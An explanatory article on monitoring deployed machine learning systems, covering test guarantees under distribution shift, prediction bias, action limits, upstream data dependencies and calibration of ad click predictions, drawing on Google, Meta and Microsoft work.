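# Live monitoring of deployed machine learning systems: prediction bias, action limits and upstream data producers

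## Why tests before release are not enough

Live monitoring of a machine learning system means measuring whether it still does its job while people are using it, and stepping in when it does not. Companies do this with spam filters, fraud checks and product rankings. Unlike ordinary software, these systems behave according to data that keep changing after the engineers have run the last test.

Engineers at Google thought tests alone were not enough, and gave an early and still useful account of what to monitor in a running system. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues proposed checking whether the system's predictions match outcomes on average, whether it takes more actions than it plausibly should, and whether the systems that supply its data are healthy. The paper was the full version of a 2014 workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and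 colleagues, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, which warned that quick wins with machine learning can bring massive maintenance costs later.

### A spam filter and its tests

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes partly from a model fitted to data. The system includes the data pipelines and code around the model. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect old messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and these marks are the labels. They turn each message into features, which are input values such as the number of links, the presence of certain words or a reputation score for the sender. A training program finds the weights that best reproduce the labels, and the resulting model estimates the probability that a new message is spam. Ordinary code then moves the message to the spam folder if that probability is above a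 threshold, say 0.9.

A unit test checks one component by itself against a known answer. For example, the link counter must return 3 when given a message with three links. An end-to-end test runs the whole system on an arriving message and checks which folder it lands in. Engineers can run end-to-end tests on thousands of labelled messages held back from training and count the mistakes.

Both kinds of test compare a payroll program with its specification, but a spam filter has no complete specification because nobody can write down the rule that separates spam from everything else. Sculley and colleagues extend this point to the whole field, writing that engineers need machine learning "in exactly those cases" where they cannot express the behaviour in software logic without outside data. Breck, Cai and colleagues, who list 28 tests and monitoring needs for such systems, give the same reason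 why specific tests are hard to write. Testers have to rely on examples from the past instead. Even a canary release, which gives a new version a small share of live traffic before it gets the rest, tests that version only on traffic from the days on which the release runs.

### What a clean test result guarantees

Suppose the filter sorts 10,000 held-out messages without a single mistake. Let $p$ be its true failure rate on messages like these. If the messages are independent draws, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

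$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

If a spam filter makes no mistakes on 10,000 test messages, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a filter with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a million messages a day, a failure rate just under that limit would still mean about 300 mistakes daily. The calculation also assumes that the test messages are independent. If the spam among them came from only twenty campaigns, each sending near-copies of one text, the test covered something closer to twenty pieces of spam than to thousands.

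The larger problem is that the guarantee covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the test set. Write $P$ for the distribution of messages and labels in testing and $Q$ for the distribution in use. Let the loss $\ell$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad each decision was, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\left|\,E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]\,\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

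where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of cases. To see why, write the increase in expected loss as a sum over all possible cases, each contributing its loss times the change in its probability. The sum is largest if the loss is 1 on every case that has become more common and 0 on every other case. It then equals the total probability that those cases have gained, which is the total variation distance. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers a fall in expected loss.

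Suppose spammers then launch a campaign unlike anything in the test set, and it makes up 5% of all mail while the other 95% keeps its old mixture. The distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is 0.05, so the failure rate in use could be as high as about 5%, more than 160 times the ceiling suggested by the clean test. Together, the two results show that after $n$ clean test cases, the failure rate in use is at most roughly $3/n + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. A million clean messages would shrink the first term to 3 in a million, but more testing on old mail can't reduce the second term. Nobody knows the size of that term before release, because $Q$ describes mail that hasn't been sent yet.

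The bound is an upper limit and is often far too pessimistic. If every message sent in January carries a date that no test message carried, the distance is 1, the largest value possible, yet a filter that ignores dates works exactly as well as before. But spammers try to bring about the worst case in the derivation, in which precisely the messages that the filter gets wrong become more common. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) describes how they pad messages with legitimate words, misspell suspicious ones and hide text in images. They can then send more of the messages that get through.

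How much performance filters lose in practice varies widely. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect phishing from features of web addresses. It caught 86.3% of phishing links from 2016 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of a dataset and tests on the rest. Trained on the 2016 data, it caught 56.9% of phishing links from 2024, and the share of harmless addresses it wrongly flagged rose from 10.8% to 19.3%. Age alone probably does not explain the drop, because the same model caught a smaller share of phishing links from 2019 (56.2%) than from 2021 (65.9%), and the datasets come from different repositories.

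The spam review reports the same complication with email. One of its filters, trained on a set from 2007, reached 99.38% accuracy on that set and 76.45% on a set from 2010. But the filter also recognised 97.23% of the messages in a spam-only archive from 2018, and its accuracy was only 37.37% on mail from 2000 that came from a mailing list for linguists. The source of the mail seems to matter at least as much as its date. The filter's future users are a different source too, so its accuracy in tests before release may not hold for their mail.

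Not every filter degrades quickly, however. *AURA* (2026) describes an email threat detector with an F1 score of 0.986 on mail resembling its training data and between 0.944 and 0.950 on two outside collections spanning 2015 to 2025. (F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are malicious with the share of malicious messages that the detector flags.) The loss of about four points over a decade of attacks is modest, but it may be somewhat understated. The legitimate messages in both outside collections come from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so only the malicious messages reflect changes over the decade.

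The model with the highest test score before release may be the one that degrades fastest afterwards. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the data up to a given period and then scored each model on every earlier and later period, using American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. The models that were most accurate on data from their own period tended to degrade fastest, because their accuracy depended on fine details specific to that period. Large models that were pretrained on broad data and then frozen were less accurate at first but declined more gradually.

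### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Dataset shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It helps to split the joint distribution of the features $X$ and the outcome $Y$ into two factors, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$.

Covariate shift, or feature drift, occurs when $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. For example, an election increases the number of political newsletters, but any given newsletter is as likely to be spam as it was before. Concept drift occurs when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input now predicts a different outcome. A message saying that a parcel is waiting and a small fee is due might once have come mostly from couriers and now come mostly from thieves, which changes the correct label for the same text.

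The overall share of spam, $P(Y)$, can also change, and *"In vivo" spam filtering* pointed out in 2004 that this alone can change which of two filters makes fewer mistakes. Suppose filter A misses 1% of spam and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 4% and wrongly blocks 1%. When 80% of mail is spam, A makes mistakes on 1.8% of messages and B on 3.4%, so a test at that time would correctly pick A. If the share of spam later falls to 40%, A makes mistakes on 3.4% of messages and B on 2.2%, even though neither filter has changed.

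For monitoring, the difference between these changes is when they become visible. The system records its inputs at once, so a change in them can show up within minutes. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can leave the inputs looking normal, and then it shows up only when labels arrive, which can take a while. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud that surfaces only with a later chargeback and loan defaults that come months after the lending decision.

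They also add a complication missing from the textbook split, which is that the features a model receives can be recorded wrongly. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them really are about to leave. If an identifier mismatch stops the software from matching users to their listening history, it fills in zeros, and recorded activity falls in much the same way even though users behave as before. Many of the users recorded as inactive are then active and content, so the relation between the recorded features and the outcome has changed.

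Mistaking a data fault for a real change in the population can lead to a poor estimate of a model's performance. Leest and colleagues tested a standard method for estimating performance without labels, which reweights old labelled cases until they resemble the new inputs. The method assumes that the population has changed. When behaviour had changed, its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.01 on average. But when they set the activity data to zero for half the rows, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had happened.

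So an alarm about changed inputs gives an engineer a reason to investigate, but little more. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, that many shifts do no harm and some failures produce no detectable shift. In their example, page visits by younger users drop. The same alarm could result from a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a rival's sale that has changed what customers do, or a fault in the data feed. The engineer should wait in the first case and retrain the model in the second, while in the third someone needs to repair the feed.

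### Why changing one input changes the use of the others

In conventional software, engineers try to build parts with firm boundaries so they can change and test one part without rechecking the rest. Sculley and colleagues argue that learned systems erode these boundaries, a problem they summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training chooses all the weights together, so the right weight for one feature depends on the information the other features supply.

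Changing one feature can alter the weight a model gives to another. Suppose a spam filter uses two features on a common scale, a count of suspicious words and a bad-reputation score for the sender. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with the spam label, and they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The best linear fit gives each feature a weight of $(0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.6)/(1 - 0.8^2) \approx 0.33$. Then the team that supplies the reputation score changes its method, and the new score is so noisy that its correlations halve, to 0.3 with the label and 0.4 with the word count. After retraining, the word count has a weight of $(0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.3)/(1 - 0.4^2) \approx 0.57$, and the reputation score has 0.07. The word counter is unchanged and still passes every unit test, but the word count's weight has grown by about 70%, and a spammer who avoids suspicious words can now evade the filter much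 more easily.

If nobody retrains the model, its weights stay the same, but its scores have shifted and the threshold of 0.9 is now in the wrong place. Retraining does not make an old threshold safe either. Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may stop being valid once the model updates on new data.

Correcting an error in an input can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose the reputation score had always run too high, and the filter had learned to discount it. If the supplying team fixes the bug, their own tests improve, but the filter still discounts a score that is now correct. Sculley and colleagues give this kind of silent correction as an example of an unstable data dependency, an input whose behaviour changes over time, often because another team owns it. A common remedy is to freeze a copy of the input until someone has checked the new version, but the frozen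 copy becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both versions.

### The 2015 proposal

Sculley and colleagues consider unit tests and end-to-end tests valuable, but argue that in a changing world they do not provide enough evidence that a system is working as intended. They say long-term reliability also requires live monitoring combined with automated response. Deciding what to monitor is hard because a system that is supposed to adapt has few properties that should stay fixed. They offer three signals as "starting points", based on their experience of running systems at Google. They report no experiment, so the paper does not show how many faults each signal caught or how often it raised an alert when nothing needed fixing.

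Prediction bias, which here has nothing to do with social prejudice, is the average prediction minus the average observed outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)$, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability that message $i$ is spam and $y_i$ is 1 if it turned out to be spam and 0 otherwise. If the filter's probabilities average 40% in a week when 46% of messages prove to be spam, the bias is −6 percentage points. A model fitted to past data should usually get the average right, so a sudden gap suggests that conditions have changed since the training data were collected. Sculley and colleagues call prediction bias "a surprisingly useful diagnostic" but acknowledge that a useless model can also have zero bias. For example, a model that gives every message a probability of 40% has no bias in a week with 40% spam, even though it can't distinguish spam from other mail. Errors can also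 cancel. A filter that runs five points too high on Portuguese mail and five points too low on an equal volume of English mail has no overall bias, which is why they recommend computing the bias for separate slices, such as one language or one country, as well as for the total.

An action limit is a preset bound on how much or how often a system may act. If a filter normally sends 45% of mail to the spam folder and has never exceeded 60% in a day, its operators might set the limit at 75%. They can see that 90% is far too high without waiting for any message to be labelled. Sculley and colleagues recommend limits broad enough not to be triggered by accident, with an automatic alert that brings in a person when one is breached. But a broad limit misses moderate problems, such as a filter blocking all the mail from one small bank, which would not bring the total near 75%.

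The remaining signal concerns upstream producers, the systems and teams whose output the learned system takes as input. They need monitoring because a model will usually return a confident-looking number for whatever values it receives, so a stale reputation list won't crash the spam filter. Sculley and colleagues therefore want each producer to meet a service level objective, a measurable target that takes the learned system's needs into account. For the reputation list, the target might be data no more than ten minutes old 99.9% of the time, which permits about 43 minutes of lateness in a 30-day month. A team that updates the list hourly may consider it healthy even though whole spam campaigns come and go between updates.

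"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also recommends sending any alert from an upstream data producer to the learned system's control plane, the part that configures, starts, stops and redirects the parts doing the work. The control plane could then drop a stale feature or switch to a simpler model before bad decisions pile up. If the learned system misses its own targets, every system that uses its output should be alerted too. Alerting them all is hard because, according to the paper, other teams often start using a model's predictions without telling anyone.

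"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues for automated response mostly on grounds of speed. The world changes in real time, and waiting for an engineer to answer an alert can be too slow for urgent problems. The paper calls systems that respond without direct human intervention "often well worth the investment", but it doesn't propose removing people entirely. When a system reaches an action limit, a person still investigates.

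A recent failure at Gmail shows that automated monitoring can detect a problem quickly and that an automatic response can prolong it. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a component that analyses incoming mail suffered a temporary error on 24 January 2026. Automated monitoring alerted engineers within ten minutes, but spam checking kept failing at high rates for another 4 hours and 43 minutes while they added capacity and switched off some functions. Affected users saw a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned their messages. The outage outlasted the original error because a mechanism automatically retried failed requests, and the retries overwhelmed the spam-checking systems.

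## Advertising: comparing predicted with observed click rates

Prediction bias is easiest to monitor where outcomes are plentiful and arrive quickly, as in search advertising. Each time someone searches, the search company predicts how likely that person is to click each candidate ad, and it usually learns within minutes whether they clicked the ads it showed. Holt and Sculley, two of the Google engineers behind the 2015 proposal, had already worked on such a system. In this field, an impression is one showing of an ad, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click.

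### Why an auction needs true probabilities

Many advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so an impression is worth the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. In *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, McMahan and Muralidharan (2012) describe the usual rule, which ranks candidate ads by this product, substituting the model's prediction for the unknown probability.

Suppose a florist bids $2 a click and a wedding planner bids $5, and their true click probabilities are 3% and 1%. The florist's ad is worth 6 cents an impression and the planner's 5 cents, so the florist should win. If the model predicts 2.5% and 1.5%, its average prediction is right and it ranks the two ads correctly by click probability. But the estimated values become 5 cents for the florist and 7.5 cents for the planner, so the planner wins.

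Doubling all the predicted click rates would not change their order, but it would still do damage. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's search ads model, notes that the system often shows no ads at all. It makes that choice by comparing the value of an ad with that of an empty space, so doubling the predicted click rate makes a poor ad look worth showing. The predictions also affect the prices that advertisers pay.

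### Bias and calibration by formula

Prediction bias is again the average prediction minus the average outcome. Here the prediction $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of a click on impression $i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Some advertising papers subtract the average prediction from the average outcome instead, and some use a ratio.

Calibration asks for more. A model is calibrated if $P(Y=1\mid \hat p=p)=p$ at every level $p$, so that people click on 1% of the impressions with a prediction of 1% and on 8% of those with a prediction of 8%. To measure departures from this, engineers sort the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins and compute the expected calibration error,

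$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\bar p_m-\bar y_m\right|,$$

where $\bar p_m$ is the average prediction in bin $B_m$ and $\bar y_m$ the observed click rate there. Absolute values cannot cancel, so the expected calibration error is never smaller than the size of the overall bias. If the florist and the planner get equal numbers of impressions, the overall bias is zero, but the calibration error is half a percentage point, or 50 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point).

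The reason to expect zero bias in the first place comes from the way these models learn. Logistic regression, the classic method for click prediction, sets $\hat p_i=\sigma(b+w\cdot x_i)$, where $x_i$ holds the features, $w$ their weights, $b$ is a constant called the intercept, and $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the values that minimise the log loss,

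$$L=-\sum_i\left[y_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\right].$$

The derivative of one term with respect to $b+w\cdot x_i$ works out to $\hat p_i-y_i$. The intercept enters every term with a coefficient of 1, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i).$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero, which means that the average prediction on the training data equals the average outcome exactly.

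Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. The predicted probabilities still sum to the number of observed clicks in the training data as long as the penalty excludes the intercept $b$. If it includes a term $\lambda b^2/2$, then $\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i)=-\lambda b$. Clicks are rare, so $b is normally negative and the predictions are too high on average. A teaching page from Google lists overly strong penalties among the causes of prediction bias, along with buggy pipelines, noisy data, unrepresentative training samples and missing features.

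The same derivation works for slices that have their own feature in the model. If an unpenalised feature is 1 for impressions from Brazil and 0 for all others, the derivative of the loss with respect to its weight is the same sum taken over Brazil alone, so the training bias in Brazil is also zero. A slice without its own feature, such as Brazilian searches for hotels on a phone, has no such guarantee. Anil and colleagues report the same pattern in Google's neural network, where training on log loss typically removes the aggregate bias but often leaves a bias on individual examples.

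A well-trained model starts with an average bias of about zero. If live impressions came from the same distribution as the training data, the bias would stay near zero, apart from chance and a little overfitting. A move away from zero therefore signals a change, but an engineer cannot identify the change from the bias alone.

### Telling a real gap from chance

Even perfect predictions rarely match the observed click rate exactly, because clicks are partly random. If each prediction is right and the impressions are independent, the observed rate varies around the average prediction with a standard error of

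$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

If the predicted click rate is 2.0% and the observed rate is 1.9%, the gap is 0.1 percentage points. On a million impressions, the standard error is 0.014 points, so the gap is about seven standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. On 5,000 impressions, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the same gap is half a standard error. That is 95 clicks instead of the predicted 100, a difference too small to justify an investigation.

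*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on calibration at Meta, separates the size of a calibration error from the strength of the evidence for it. In its illustration, two models both have a calibration error of 0.05, which is 20 standard errors for one model and 2 for the other. The paper's measure takes the largest gap over any range of predictions, so even a calibrated model scores about 1.6 standard errors on average, and a score of 2 is close to what chance alone would produce.

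Checking more slices produces more false alarms. If a company checks 500 slices every hour and raises an alarm at three standard errors, chance alone produces about 32 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to five standard errors removes nearly all of them, but a slice then needs about 490,000 impressions, rather than about 176,000, before a gap of 0.1 percentage points at a 2% click rate can trigger an alarm. Both figures are too low because impressions are not fully independent. One news story can change the behaviour of thousands of people in the same hour.

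*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) suggests requiring at least ten or so cases in each group so that the estimates are not mostly noise. That minimum is far too low for clicks, because ten impressions at a 2% click rate produce only 0.2 clicks on average.

Late clicks cause a different kind of false alarm, which more data does not prevent. Until a click reaches the log, its impression is counted as one without a click. Suppose the true rate is 2.0%, the model is exactly right, and a tenth of the clicks arrive after the hourly count closes. The observed rate is then 1.8%, and on a million impressions the apparent bias is 14 standard errors. Engineers can wait longer before counting, or divide the count by the share of clicks that normally arrives in time. The second method is faster but fails when the delay itself changes, for example because a logging server has fallen behind. If the model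 also trains on the early counts, its predictions become too low. Purchases after a click can take much longer to appear, and outcomes that arrive weeks late need other methods.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose Brazil and Japan each supply 500,000 impressions. The model predicts a click rate of 2.4% in Brazil, where the observed rate is 1.9%, and 1.6% in Japan, where the observed rate is 2.1%. The predicted and observed rates both average 2.0% across the two countries, so the overall bias is zero, but the gap within each country is more than 20 standard errors. The auction overvalues Brazilian impressions by about 26% and undervalues Japanese ones by about 24%.

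The expected calibration error detects this only if the bins separate the countries. If both countries receive predictions across the whole range, predictions that are too high for one can cancel out predictions that are too low for the other in every bin. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. These groups are difficult to choose, so Tax and colleagues use an algorithm to find them. Engineers name the features they care about, such as country or age, and a set of decision trees searches for combinations of feature values and score ranges where predictions are off, then corrects them. Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, 24 did significantly better with it than with a single correction curve for all cases. On another Meta platform, the expected calibration error improved for 86% of more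 than 120 models.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCO*, describe a real case of cancelling errors, also at Meta. The model predicted the chance that a click would lead to a conversion, such as a purchase. People who tapped an ad's call-to-action button converted at nearly four times the rate of people who liked or commented on it, but the system counted both as clicks. Predictions were too low for button taps and too high for likes and comments, while overall calibration was close to perfect. They fixed this by predicting a separate conversion rate for each type of click and weighting the two rates by the predicted chance of each type. This removed more than 99% of the calibration error by click type and raised conversions per click by 2.8% in a live test.

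An engineer who groups predictions by something learned only afterwards should expect to find bias even in a perfect model. The type of a click, for example, is unknown until the click happens. If half the clicks on an ad will be button taps that convert at 8% and half will be likes that convert at 2%, the best possible prediction beforehand is 5%, which is three points too low for the taps and three points too high for the likes. Shen and colleagues prove that no single prediction can be right for both. They also show that an ideal model's combined score would be the same with or without the split by click type, so their gains come from making the estimation easier for a model of limited size.

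### The model that always predicts the average

A model can pass the bias check by always predicting the average, a limitation acknowledged in the 2015 proposal. The expected calibration error doesn't detect this either. If people click on 2% of impressions and the model predicts 2% for every one, all the predictions fall in a single bin and both measures are zero. Such a model is useless in an auction, because it multiplies every bid by the same number and the highest bidder still wins.

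Comparing click rates by slice helps somewhat, since a constant prediction of 2% is wrong in any country where the click rate is not 2%. But a model that predicts only each country's average would pass that check too. Log loss also reflects how well the predictions separate likely clicks from unlikely ones. Suppose half of all impressions have a true click probability of 3.5% and half 0.5%. A model that always predicts 2% and a model that predicts the correct probability for each half are both unbiased, but the first has an average log loss of about 0.098 and the second about 0.092.

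The objection matters less for detecting change than for judging a new model. A company would notice a constant model in its first test, and live monitoring starts with a model whose predictions already distinguish between ads. But a fault that blanks out most of the features can push a good model toward constant predictions, so engineers need to measure both prediction bias and how well the predictions distinguish between ads.

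### Google's practice in 2013

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google ran its search ads model. The model learned continuously, and the system recorded its prediction for each new impression before training on the outcome, so every impression also served as a test case. Google aggregated the results hourly and broke them down by categories such as country, search topic and page layout.

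The metrics included log loss and a measure of ranking quality. The lowest achievable log loss depends on the click rate, which differs between countries and changes over the day, so a rise in log loss may only mean that more people are clicking. The team therefore measured the percentage difference between each model and a baseline model on the same data. Because there were hundreds of sensible ways to slice the data, they also built a visual tool that showed models as rows and slices as columns, with colours marking where a model did better or worse than the baseline.

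McMahan and colleagues call a gap between the average predicted and observed click rates on a slice "systematic bias". They attribute it to wrong modelling assumptions, flaws in the learning algorithm, or relevant information that is unavailable in training or in live use. (Changes to inputs can matter as well, and Google kept an index of the signals that its models used.) To remove the bias they passed each prediction $p$ through a correction function fitted to observed clicks, with the option of a separate function for each part of the data. The simplest was

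$$\tau(p)=\gamma p^{\kappa},$$

where $\gamma$ scales all predictions and $\kappa$ lets the correction differ between low and high ones. Isotonic regression gave better results. It fits whatever non-decreasing curve comes closest to the data, and it substantially reduced the bias at both ends of the range.

Google's teaching page advises against such correction layers on the grounds that they treat the symptom rather than the cause, and that teams come to rely on them to fix all of a model's faults. The ads team had a reason to use one anyway, because accurate probabilities let other engineers improve the auction without worrying about the model's internals. If a correction layer is refitted every day, the corrected bias keeps returning toward zero even while the underlying model gets worse, so a team that uses one should also track the bias before correction.

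### Why correction has no guarantee

McMahan and colleagues warn that, without strong extra assumptions, feedback in the system makes theoretical guarantees about the effect of calibration impossible. This feedback arises because the predictions determine which ads people see, and the next correction is based on clicks on those ads.

McMahan and Muralidharan had worked this out the year before with small examples. Suppose showing an ad costs 1 unit, and the system shows an ad only when its bid times its predicted click probability is at least 1. Two ads have the same features, so the model gives them the same prediction. One has a bid of 4 and a true click rate of 70%, the other a bid of 2 and a true click rate of 10%. If the prediction is 70%, both ads qualify, and the observed click rate is 40%. The engineers correct the prediction to 40%. Now only the first ad qualifies, since $2\times0.4$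 is less than 1, and the observed rate is 70%. They correct the prediction back to 70%, and the cycle repeats. The bias swings between +30 and −30 points for as long as the corrections continue, even though users' behavior has not changed.

Correction can also leave the system stuck with a poor selection of ads. In another of their examples, one ad has a click rate of 50% and a bid of 2.0, a group of 100 ads always gets clicks and bids 1.9, and another group of 100 never gets clicks and bids 1.8. With a prediction of 54%, the system shows the single ad and the good group, for a total value of 90, but almost every impression gets a click, so the prediction looks far too low. When it is corrected to about 99.5%, the system also shows the group that never gets clicks, and the total value drops to −10 and the observed click rate to 50%. When the prediction is then corrected to 50%, the system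 shows only the single ad, which has a value of zero. That ad's click rate is exactly 50%, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated and no longer changes.

Both cases are constructed and depend on the bid containing information about the click rate that the prediction lacks. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that when neither the bid nor the search adds such information, some correction is both calibrated and best for the auction. They call this assumption strong but not unreasonable for real systems.

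Selecting the ads with the highest predictions can create bias even without repeated correction. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two ads that each have a true click rate of 50%. The model independently predicts 60% or 40% for each ad with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. But the auction picks the ad with the higher prediction, which is 60% three times out of four, so the average prediction for the winners is 55%. The paper's proposed remedy estimates the noise in the predictions and shrinks them toward the average accordingly, without changing the order of the ads.

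Anil and colleagues addressed part of the problem during training by adding terms to the objective that push the average bias toward zero on chosen slices of the data, including rare situations such as a popular ad at the bottom of the page. On three such slices, the bias fell by 15%, 75% and 43%, while the loss rose by only 0.03%.

### Microsoft: a good score that went bad on the way to the auction

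*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements that engineers at Microsoft Ads made on a running system. It follows one score, the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, from the model that produced it, through a stage that filters candidate ads, to the auction that used it. The team compared the score with judgments of relevance against a written rubric, not with clicks, so they could also measure calibration on ads that no user saw and that therefore had no click data.

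The expected calibration error at the model's output was 156 basis points in one region and 185 in the other. Just before the auction, it was 784 and 809 basis points, although the model had not changed. Among the highest-scoring ads, the share that were relevant was 6 to 24 percentage points lower than the scores implied.

The first pair of figures may be mostly noise. The team sampled 25,000 candidates per region at each stage and sorted them into 50 bins of 500. With bins of that size, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an average error of roughly 110 to 180 basis points for relevance rates between 90% and 50%. The model's output was probably about as well calibrated as this test can detect, but chance cannot explain the jump to around 800 basis points.

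To find the cause, Somani and colleagues split the bias after filtering into three parts. Sort the scores into bins. Let $r_b$ be the average score minus the average outcome in bin $b$ before the filter, and $r_b'$ the same quantity among the ads that survive it. Let $p_b$ and $p_b'$ be the shares of ads in that bin before and after. Then, with the signs arranged to match the definition of prediction bias above,

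$$\sum_b p_b' r_b' \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_b p_b r_b}_{\text{inherited error}}+\underbrace{\sum_b (p_b'-p_b)\,r_b}_{\text{composition shift}}+\underbrace{\sum_b p_b'(r_b'-r_b)}_{\text{residual shift}}.$$

The inherited error was present before the filter ran. Composition shift occurs when the filter keeps more ads from bins where the score was already wrong. Residual shift occurs when, among ads with the same score, the filter keeps those with better or worse outcomes than the rest. For example, suppose 100 ads have a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are relevant. If the filter also favours high bids, and the high bidders happen to be less relevant, it might keep 50 ads of which only 40 are relevant. Each still has a score of 0.9, but the correct score is now 0.8.

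Residual shift accounted for nearly all of the bias at Microsoft. It contributed 7.5 points in the first region, where the total bias was 7.3, and 7.0 points in the second, where the total was 7.8. The other two parts were under one point each. Retraining the model to be better calibrated at its own output could not have fixed the bias from residual shift.

A calibrated score stays calibrated after filtering if the filter looks only at the score. If 90% of ads with a score of 0.9 are relevant, that remains true after every ad scoring below 0.5 is dropped. (The model imagined by Fan and colleagues is not an exception, because it was never calibrated. Its predictions are right on average for each ad, but ads with a prediction of 60% get clicks only half the time.) A filter can make the score miscalibrated when it uses information about the outcome that the score lacks. Somani and colleagues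 tested this by simulating filters on two public datasets. On data from the advertising company Criteo, a filter with extra information shifted the bias by about 7 points, compared with less than one point when the score and the filter used the same features. On a set of video recommendations, the shift stayed below one point even with extra information, so the size of the problem varies a lot.

To correct the scores, the team fitted an isotonic curve to about 500,000 judged ads that had survived the filter in an earlier week, and applied it just before the auction. They then ran a 20-day A/B test on a random 5% of searches in the two regions, comparing the corrected score with the original and changing nothing else.

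| Measure | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before the auction (basis points) | 784 → 314 | 809 → 234 |
| Calibration error among ads shown (basis points) | 633 → 233 | 711 → 143 |
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click-through rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Quick returns after a click, a sign of dissatisfaction | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Revenue per thousand | +0.2% (not significant) | −0.1% (not significant) |

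The original scores were too high, so ads that should have failed the quality threshold were passing it. With corrected scores, the system showed fewer ads, and people clicked on a larger share of them. Total clicks probably fell, because coverage fell by more than the click-through rate rose. Somani and colleagues conclude that revenue did not measurably fall. That conclusion fits best if the revenue figure is per thousand searches. If it is per thousand ads shown, total revenue would have dropped along with coverage.

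A check on the model's output would have found no problem at any point. The bias has to be measured where a decision depends on the prediction. The correction also has to be repeated, because it changes which ads get through and so changes the population it was fitted to. The feedback loop that McMahan and Muralidharan described is weaker here because the labels cover ads that lost the auction, but it is still present.

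### When a fresh correction adds error

The obvious automatic response to bias that comes and goes is to refit the correction constantly on the latest data. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested this on 40.4 million ad impressions from ten days in 2014, released by the advertising company Avazu. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and had them predict each of the next four days, then repeated the exercise with both periods moved one day later. For each test day, Liu fitted two standard corrections, isotonic regression and Platt scaling (a logistic curve with two parameters), on the six hours just before the test period.

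The best correction cut the expected calibration error by 61%. But 14 to 17 of the 48 corrections made it worse, depending on the random seed used in training. In the worst case, the logistic regression's error rose from 0.54 to 1.12 percentage points.

The correction failed in that worst case mainly because the bias changed overnight, not because there was too little data. In the six hours before it, which held about a million impressions, the model's predictions were 0.71 points too low. That is roughly 20 standard errors, far too large a bias to be chance. The next day, the same model's predictions were 0.31 points too high, so a correction that raised them made things worse. A standard error measures the uncertainty about the bias in the hours already observed, and doesn't show whether the bias will be the same the next day.

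Covering more hours helped a good deal. On the test days where a fair comparison was possible, corrections based on six hours of data did harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, while those based on twelve hours did harm in 3 to 5. With 24 hours the count rose to between 9 and 11, and Liu could not establish why. The spread of hours mattered much more than the number of impressions. A 5% sample of the twelve-hour data, spread over the same twelve hours, delivered 88% of the improvement that the full twelve-hour data gave compared with using a single hour of data.

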